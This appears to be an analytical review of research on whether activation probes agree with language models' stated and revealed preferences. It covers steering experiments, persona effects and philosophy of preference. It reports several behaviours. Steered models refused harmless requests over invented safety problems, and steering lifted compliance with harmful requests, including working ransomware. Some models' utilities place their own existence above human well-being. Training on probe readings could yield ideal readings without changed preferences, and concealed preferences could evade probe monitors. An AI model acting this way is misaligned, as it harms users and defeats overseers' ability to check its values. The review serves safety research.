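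The researchers counted an effect only if it differed from the average effect of random directions by more than 3.5 standard deviations. Directions built from descriptions of risk-taking people or broad personality profiles met this threshold in 31 of 40 tests on questionnaires and in none of the 40 tests on the games. Directions built from a model's own decisions met it in all 16 tests on the games but had weak and inconsistent effects on the questionnaires. By combining one direction of each kind with opposite signs, the researchers could usually make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks, or the reverse.

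If a single attitude to risk controlled both answers, these directions should have changed both. But the directions built from decisions kept only 7% of their effect in the other game, so they don't represent a general attitude to risk either. A direction from the card game might encode little more than how many cards to turn over. Directions built from explicit instructions to take or avoid risks did change both questionnaire answers and game choices, but Kocielnik and colleagues found that only 32% of the effect on the games remained after they removed superficial cues, such as a tendency to choose larger quantities.

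Models' reports about their own activations can be even less informative. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), eight models did no better than chance at reporting whether researchers had altered their processing. Linear probes detected the same alterations with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0%, where guessing would give 50%. A model fine-tuned for the task made almost perfect reports, so the test could detect success. The result is a good reason not to check a probe by asking the model whether the reading is right, although detecting an alteration is different from knowing one's preferences.

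### Stated principles and specific decisions

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han compared language models' stated principles with their decisions. They wrote 23 general questions and several specific cases for each. For example, GPT-4.1 said it was morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it chose to swerve a car into one pedestrian to avoid hitting five. But it chose not to swerve when swerving would hit two people instead of one.

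For each general question, the researchers used ten paraphrases to estimate how often the model endorsed a principle, and calculated

D = |P(follows the principle in specific cases) − P(endorses it in general)|

The average D was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model that always endorsed a principle but followed it in 63% of cases would have a D of 0.37. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, so *Alignment Revisited* leaves it out of the comparison.

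Some of this deviation could be noise, because D can't be negative, so random differences don't cancel out. If a model gave ten answers of each kind at random, D would average 0.18. The questions also don't always measure the model's values. One is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, which is a belief about people. In the matching cases, the model is told that it is Peter, or Kate, and asked which of two people it likes. GPT-4.1 chose the better-looking candidate as Peter and the richer one as Kate. It explained Kate's choice by compatibility, but only the name and gender had changed, which is good evidence against that explanation. This still isn't a conflict between a value and a choice. The car example is closer to one, though a person could also accept one death to save five and refuse to accept two.

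The measured gap between stated and revealed values also depends on which answers researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* ranked 16 values for each of 24 models, once from abstract comparisons and once from 3,000 moral dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the two rankings correlated at about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side every time. When it could also answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, the correlation rose to about 0.7. The rankings leave out neutral answers, so weak preferences no longer counted. Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas too brought the correlation close to zero or below it for many models, because too few decisions remained to rank the values. These setups measure different things about a model that often has no clear preference, and none of them gives the true gap.

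A more exact comparison is possible when a stated value implies a particular decision. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, had models decide whether patients had a condition such as diabetes, with the option to defer. Separately, the models estimated the probability p of the condition and stated how costly each kind of error was. Leaving deferral aside, a diagnosis has the lower expected cost when

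p × (cost of missing the condition) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

If a model says that missing a condition is ten times as bad as a false alarm, it should diagnose the condition whenever the probability that a patient has it is above 1/11, or about 9%. If it behaves as though missing the condition were only three times as bad, it will diagnose only above 25%. The stated and actual values then lead to different decisions only for patients whose probability is between 9% and 25%, so how often they disagree depends on how many such patients the test includes.

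The models' stated costs predicted between 24% and 60% of their decisions, and costs fitted to the decisions predicted between 61% and 82%. Yamin and colleagues tested the fitted costs on the same decisions they were fitted to, which gives them an advantage, but it should be small because only two cost ratios could be adjusted. The gap varied a lot between models. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the best stated costs predicted 28% of decisions and the fitted ones 82%. For Llama 4 Scout, the figures were 60% and 61%. These costs count as valuations here because they weigh one outcome against another, but the researchers had no internal reading to compare them with.

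### From forced choices to other behaviour

Fitted utilities predicted 92% of GPT-4o's held-out forced choices, but they were less accurate when models answered in their own words. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility just over 60% of the time, and smaller models did so less often.

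That figure isn't directly comparable with 92%, because naming the best of many options is harder than picking the better of two. Suppose one painting beats each of nine others 90% of the time in pairs. Under Luce's rule, it has a strength of 9 and the others have a strength of 1 each, so the model should pick it from all ten only 9/18 = 50% of the time. Randomness in choice could therefore explain a score of 60%, even if the model used the same values in both formats. The model might also name whichever painting is most famous. A fairer test would compare the answers with the probabilities that the utilities imply for the full list, instead of counting how often the top option wins.

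Wang and colleagues found better agreement between free behaviour and forced choice. They let models write about anything they wanted, then constructed questions that would elicit similar text. When models had to choose which of two questions to answer, nearly all preferred these questions to every category of real question, including explanations of concepts and relationship advice. Both measures are behavioural, and their agreement needn't involve a value. A model may pick such questions because they elicit the text it most readily produces.

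Value rankings also carry over from single answers to longer conversations, at least for large differences. In a research note on the Alignment Forum, Tim Hua and colleagues (2026) used 43,960 chat questions that each set two values against each other, such as legal justice and sharing experience. An automated grader scored how strongly each answer expressed the two values, and a Bradley–Terry model turned these scores into a ranking of values for each language model. On held-out questions, the rankings correctly predicted which value the answer would express more strongly 88.1% of the time for Grok-4, but only 62.4% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini.

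The researchers then had an AI auditor draw each of the four models with the most predictable values into conversations that tested 20 pairs of values. The rankings predicted the results better than chance, though less well for GPT-4.1-mini, whose values were closer together. It ranked "dramatic craft" above "narrative restraint" by 1.73 on the logit scale, which implies that the first wins 85% of the time, while Grok-4's gap of 7.10 implies over 99.9%. The researchers had chosen pairs on which they expected strong preferences, so a random sample would probably give weaker results.

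The rankings did not help predict refusals. Hua and colleagues rewrote borderline requests to appeal to values a model ranked highly, and this generally did not change whether it refused. They suggest that training gives models something like firm rules about refusals, which override other values. If so, a ranking could accurately describe a model's values in ordinary conversation and still fail to predict its response to the harmful requests that matter most for safety. The experiment was small, however, with ten handwritten requests and some variants written by Claude.

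A model can also prefer an outcome without working harder for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities that predicted an average of 94.4% of seven models' held-out choices. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. AI judges that weren't told which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for the model's favoured outcomes 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Urging the model to do well produced the better piece 76.8% of the time, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect improvement.

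This is strong evidence that those utilities don't act as incentives for writing well, but the test may have been too mild to rule out incentives in general. In three of the four groups of outcomes, both options saved lives and differed only in the people's religion or nationality, or the animals' species. A preference strong enough to settle a forced choice may be too weak to motivate extra effort. When Zhou and Ackerman offered to fund a harmful cause instead, the models' work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. *Value Leakage* also reports that models persisted for different lengths of time in a task that earned a donation, depending on who would receive it.

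## What a mismatch would mean for value alignment

Suppose a language model nearly always chooses to write a fire-safety leaflet rather than a phishing email, but a probe gives the email the higher score. A developer might worry that the model prefers fraud and has learned to hide it. Several more ordinary explanations also fit these results, and each makes a prediction that would help distinguish it from the others.

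| Explanation | Result that would point to it | What it implies for alignment |
|---|---|---|
| The probe is noisy | Most probes trained on other sets of tasks put the leaflet first | Nothing about the model's values; the probe needs more data |
| The probe reads something correlated with value, such as length or topic | Changing that feature moves the reading but not the choice | Reassuring readings are as suspect as alarming ones |
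| The choices follow no single scale | Majority choices form cycles even after averaging over both orders | There is no single ranking to correct, and whoever pairs up the options can influence the outcome |
| The value depends on the rival option or the menu | An option's reading changes with its rivals, and the new readings predict the choice | Tests have to use the menus the model will face |
| A position or threshold bias comes between valuation and answer | Averaging over both orders, or moving the threshold for "yes", restores the match | The valuation may be sound, but the model's decisions are still unreliable |
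| The persona changed between the two measurements | The match returns when both measurements use the same persona | Developers have to test every persona that users might bring out |
| The model represents one valuation and acts on another | The mismatch survives the other tests, and the reading predicts and steers behaviour in other settings | The model's values may conflict, or it may be concealing them |

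Only the last row suggests concealed or conflicting values, and a researcher who looks for mismatches will find many that belong in the other rows. At its reported accuracy, the Gemma probe puts about 17% of random pairs in the wrong order, or about 83,000 pairs for 1,000 tasks. If the model concealed its preference on another 500 pairs, checks that caught all 500 and ruled out 99% of the probe's errors would still leave 830 errors among the flagged pairs. A single mismatch is therefore weak evidence of concealment. It would be more worrying if requests for fraud repeatedly scored higher than the model's choices suggest, because random error wouldn't favour one topic. However, a probe that reads a correlate of value might.

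Even a real conflict need not involve concealment. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, discuss Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who would take the largest apple if he were at home. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple at the party, he politely takes the medium one. If only the medium and small apples are left, he takes the small one. No utility scale for apples fits both choices, because the first puts medium above small and the second puts small above medium. A reading of how much he would enjoy each apple would match neither choice, even though he isn't hiding anything.

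A model trained to refuse fraud might similarly represent the phishing email as an enjoyable piece of writing but turn it down because of a firm rule. That would fit Tim Hua and colleagues' finding that value rankings did not help predict refusals. Such a rule is less reassuring if a strong enough valuation can override it, which may be the case in Gemma. When Gilg and colleagues added the preference direction at every token, at 5% of the typical activation length, the model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 65%, and some replies contained working ransomware.

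### Patterns of choice or causes of choice

The developer's conclusion about the leaflet and the email should also depend on what a preference is. Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that Paul Samuelson set out in 1938 to rid economics of utility, largely because most economists thought nobody could measure it. His programme led to the behavioural view, on which preferring x to y just means choosing x when y is also available.

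Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended an especially strict version in 2008 under the name "mindless economics". Dietrich and List attribute three claims to them: only choices can test an economic theory, two theories that predict the same choices are equivalent, and a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some function. Gul and Pesendorfer still accept that psychology can be useful to economists, for instance as inspiration for models, as the economics blog Noahpinion (2015) points out.

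On the behavioural view, the model prefers the leaflet because it chooses it, so the mismatch can only count against the probe. The choice data might still be misleading, for example if the researcher asked too few times or always listed the leaflet first, but only more choices could show that, and the probe could at most suggest which choices to check.

This view is attractive because it requires no knowledge of how an agent decides. Beck cites the philosopher Johanna Thoma, who claims that it lets economists stay out of disputes in psychology and that it lets their theories cover agents that reach decisions in quite different ways. It also lets researchers compare the choices of two language models when they cannot see the models' activations.

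Thoma also describes a woman who drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next to keep calm for an important meeting. To fit both choices into one ranking, a theorist has to rank options as specific as "tea before an important meeting". Thoma doubts that people usually form such specific attitudes before they choose. If they don't, the ranking summarises their choices but corresponds to nothing in their minds. A language model might likewise work out each choice as it arises, and then a probe would have no stored value to find.

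Beck replies that the woman's preference could be the whole process that leads her to coffee on ordinary days and tea before meetings, whether or not she is aware of it. He adds that the process matters because someone who observed her only on days without meetings would conclude that she always ranks coffee above tea. That conclusion fits every choice so far, but it misdescribes the process behind her choices and will wrongly predict coffee before her next meeting. Beck also points out that functionalism shares the advantage of staying neutral about psychology. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, so they can attribute a preference without knowing what carries out that role.

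One of two standard objections to the behavioural view is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado, anyone who infers that he likes wasabi will predict his next meal badly. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes that theorists need some mental states to describe the options an agent is choosing between, but maintains that preference itself can remain behavioural. Even on her view, researchers have a reason to look inside a language model, because its activations may show whether it understood the two tasks as the researcher did.

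The other objection is that a preference can't cause a choice if it is the choice. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that an explanation need not cite causes and can work by unifying what it explains. This seems reasonable for an economist who wants to describe the demand for apples, but it is less helpful to a developer who needs to know which part of a model to change in order to change what it does.

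### The mental account and its limits

On the mental account, preferences are states that help cause choices. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defines a preference as a total comparative evaluation, a ranking of two options based on everything the agent considers relevant.

Dietrich and List argue that preferences are real in the same way as electrons, because science normally accepts whatever its best theories need to assume, and the best theories of choice assume preferences. Choices are then evidence of preferences, and other evidence can correct what we infer from them. The two apples the dinner guest took don't show whether he was being polite or seeking approval. To find out, Dietrich and List would look at what he says, what he does in new situations and perhaps physiological data. According to *How mindless is standard economics really?*, standard economics already uses evidence other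 than choices, because its theories have content that no choice procedure can reveal.

Their argument is weaker for a language model whose choices form cycles. If no utility scale describes those choices well, the best theory of that model may not include one, and the argument gives no reason to think the model has a single set of preferences.

If preferences are mental states, a mismatch can discredit the choice data and might be evidence that the model prefers the email after all. But the probe may still be wrong. Beck notes that on Hausman's account, people with true beliefs choose what they prefer almost by definition, because a preference is an evaluation that already includes every relevant consideration. If the model understood both tasks and still chose the leaflet, a higher score for the email would most likely mean that the probe had picked up only one consideration, such as how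 interesting the email would be to write. The choice would misrepresent the model's preference only if the model had misunderstood a task or something like a letter bias had interfered.

In Dietrich and List's version, preferences also motivate action, and motivating action is at least a sign that something is a preference. Removing the preference direction found by the probe barely changed Gemma's choices, so the direction either doesn't motivate those choices or does so alongside other directions. Dietrich and List also reject the idea that brain processes could replace mental states in explanations of choice. By the same reasoning, a direction in a model's activations could be evidence of a preference without being one.

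Christopher Clarke objects, in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, that functionalist hypotheses amount to claims about what an agent would do given various inputs. If so, the mental account isn't very different from the behavioural one. Someone who equates preferences with dispositions could count the model's behaviour under steering or after further training as more dispositions. Both sides would then have reason to run the same experiments, and they would disagree mainly about which results to call preferences. A developer needs to know what the model will do in untested situations, and on either account the choices collected so far may be compatible with several answers.

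### Butlin on desire in AI

Patrick Butlin, a philosopher at Eleos AI Research and one of the authors of the Gemma study, distinguishes several things that "valuing" can mean. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, a poster from 2021, he lists four ways in which people treat things as valuable:

- They are disposed to choose them.
- They have attitudes towards them, such as desires or comparative judgements.
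- Processes below the level of the whole person assign values to actions and outcomes, as reinforcement-learning theories propose.
- They are disposed to treat some stimuli as valuable, for instance by taking pleasure in them.

Fitted utilities summarise how a model tends to choose, while a probe most plausibly reads something like the values in the third item. The two could disagree even if both measurements are sound, and they could agree perfectly in a model that has no desires.

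Butlin also asks, in *Directive Content* (2020; abstract on PhilPeople), what makes a representation an instruction to perform an action rather than a description of the action's value. His doctoral thesis, according to a profile on organism.earth, argued that desires represent values rather than instructions. If he is right, steering Gemma into picking a task is weak evidence that the direction encodes anything like a desire. The direction might mean "this is good" or just "pick this", and both would have the same effect in a choice between two tasks.

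A direction that represents how much the model values a task should have different effects from one that only tells it to pick an option when there is nothing to pick. Gilg and colleagues' experiments with open-ended prompts are therefore more relevant evidence. When they pushed Gemma down the preference direction, it refused harmless requests because of safety problems it had made up, and it rated its willingness to help at 0 out of 10. When they pushed it up, it gave a rating of 12 out of 10, but it also turned away work it considered beneath it. An instruction to pick an option wouldn't explain these changes in attitude. A simple valuation of the task wouldn't explain the refusals at the upper end either, which might reflect a higher opinion of the assistant itself.

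Whether language models can have desires is a separate question. Butlin's forthcoming chapter *Desire in AI* considers arguments on both sides and notes that reinforcement learning resembles forms of learning associated with desire in humans and animals. He has argued elsewhere that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that systems trained only on labelled examples are not. Chatbots are a difficult case because developers first train them to predict text and then usually train them further with rewards. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* concludes that reinforcement-learning systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead may also be said to act for reasons. On an account like this, how a system learned and how it selects actions both matter, and a close match between readings and choices is not evidence of either.

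### A cheaper way to measure values

Gilg and colleagues suggest that, to the extent that probes generalise, they offer an efficient way to measure how models value tasks and outcomes. Earlier figures for Gemma allow a rough estimate of how many comparisons one probe reading could replace. Utilities based on about 15 comparisons per task had a reliability of 0.94. If comparisons behave like questions in a test, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a single comparison a reliability of 0.51. A task's measured utility would then correlate with its true utility at 0.71 after one comparison, 0.87 after three and 0.90 after four. The probe's correlation, corrected for noise in the utilities, was 0.89, so one reading is about as accurate as three to four comparisons.

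Readings are useful for screening a million tasks because the model has to process each task only once. But a researcher who needs a better estimate for one task can get it by asking for more comparisons, not by repeating the reading.

The saving also depends on the model staying the same. The assistant's probe failed on the version of Qwen fine-tuned into a sadist, so a developer checking whether training has changed a model's values would have to collect new choices, at least until the old probe passes a test on the new model.

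### Preferences the model does not state

Looking inside a model is most justified when its answers might be unreliable. Mazeika and colleagues argue that adjusting a model's outward behaviour may not be enough as AI systems become more autonomous, because their internal values could still differ from what developers intended. A probe could in principle detect this difference.

A probe trained on choices learns whatever distinguishes the options the model picked from those it rejected. If the model concealed a preference throughout the training data, the probe would reproduce the concealment. To reveal the preference, researchers would need to train a probe on choices they had reason to think were sincere, and that probe would have to generalize to the suspicious ones.

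The persona experiments partially test whether one hidden set of preferences underlies all the characters a model plays. If the assistant's preferences always underlay those of Gemma's other personas, a probe trained on one persona and applied to another should make errors that lean towards the assistant's preferences. Gilg and colleagues statistically removed the preferences of the two personas involved, then compared what remained of the predictions with the preferences of each other persona. The assistant was the second-closest match, behind the mathematician and about level with Aura and the strategist. They therefore found no sign that the assistant is special, but the method could only have detected a hidden character whose preferences resembled those of one of the seven personas.

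The findings also suggest a risk for developers who train probes to detect deception, because the training examples come from a limited range of personas, and a model that deceives people in use might be playing a very different one. The same change in activations can also have different effects depending on the persona. Steering upwards by 3% of the typical activation length raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 95% when Gemma was playing the cruel Damien Kross, but only to 45% when it was playing the default assistant.

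### Training a model on its own readings

Developers could also try to change what a model values, which Mazeika and colleagues call utility control. In a case study, they modified a model's utilities to reflect the values of a citizen assembly. This reduced the model's political biases, including in scenarios outside the training data. Since they compute utilities from choices, their result means that the model chose differently.

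Training a model to produce particular probe readings would be simpler. Developers wouldn't need to collect any choices, and the reading is a single number that standard training methods can push up or down. The danger is that the model will learn to produce the reading without the preference. A linear probe returns w · x + b, so training can raise the reading of the leaflet by any amount δ by changing the activations from x to

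x′ = x + δ w / |w|²

because w · x′ = w · x + δ. This is the smallest change to the activations that gives the desired reading, and it leaves every direction perpendicular to w as it was. If later layers base the choice on those other directions, the model will go on choosing as before while its readings become ideal. The removal experiment makes this a realistic possibility in Gemma. The developers would also have lost their measure, since the probe would give the same readings whether or not the training had changed the model's preferences.

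Gilg and colleagues did not train a model on the probe's readings, so how quickly this would happen is unknown. It might not happen at all if the direction strongly influences choice during training. Developers could check by measuring choices separately and keeping a second probe out of the training. But if the second probe shared much of the first one's direction, its readings would improve for the same bad reason. A probe with a very different direction would be a more independent check, but the ones Gilg and colleagues found in Gemma carried over poorly to new topics.

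Developers would also have to decide which persona's probe to use. The probe directions for Gemma's seven personas are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.09, although Gilg and colleagues caution that such directions can still read equivalent features. The assistant's direction also steers the other personas' choices, so training along it would probably affect those personas too, in ways the assistant's probe might not show.

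Raising a valuation can also have side effects. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma long business documents, some of which concealed an ethical problem, such as a finance chief tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. Steering the tokens that described the problem upward could suppress the warning Gemma would otherwise have given. When the researchers steered the corresponding tokens downward in a harmless version of the document, Gemma raised unfounded ethical concerns 49% of the time, compared with 2% when they steered a neutral passage instead. A model trained to represent its work more favourably might therefore become less likely to object to it.

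Monitoring avoids some of these problems, because the model isn't trained to satisfy the probe. An unusually high reading on a harmful request could prompt a closer look, and a false alarm would waste only the time spent checking it. A normal reading shouldn't be taken to rule out a problem, because the probe failed on the fine-tuned sadist.

### Why a perfect match would not show good values

A match between a probe and a model's choices would make the measurement more credible, but it wouldn't improve the model's values. If a probe predicted every choice Gemma made while playing Damien Kross, developers would know that Gemma represents cruelty as good in that role and acts accordingly. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of some models place the model's own existence above human well-being or are opposed to the interests of particular people, and a probe that reproduced those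 utilities exactly would only confirm them.

A match also covers only the situations that researchers have tested. If readings and choices agree on every one of 1,000 random pairs, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 0.3%, by the usual 95% bound of 3/n. At that rate, a model that makes a million such choices a day would depart from its readings about 3,000 times daily. The bound assumes that the tested pairs resemble the choices the model will face in use. If the model departs from its readings only in situations the tests leave out, more tests of the same kind won't reveal it.

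To judge whether a model's values are good, developers need a standard from outside the model, such as the citizen assembly that Mazeika and colleagues used. People will disagree about which standard to adopt, and more accurate probes won't resolve that disagreement because it is about ethics and politics.
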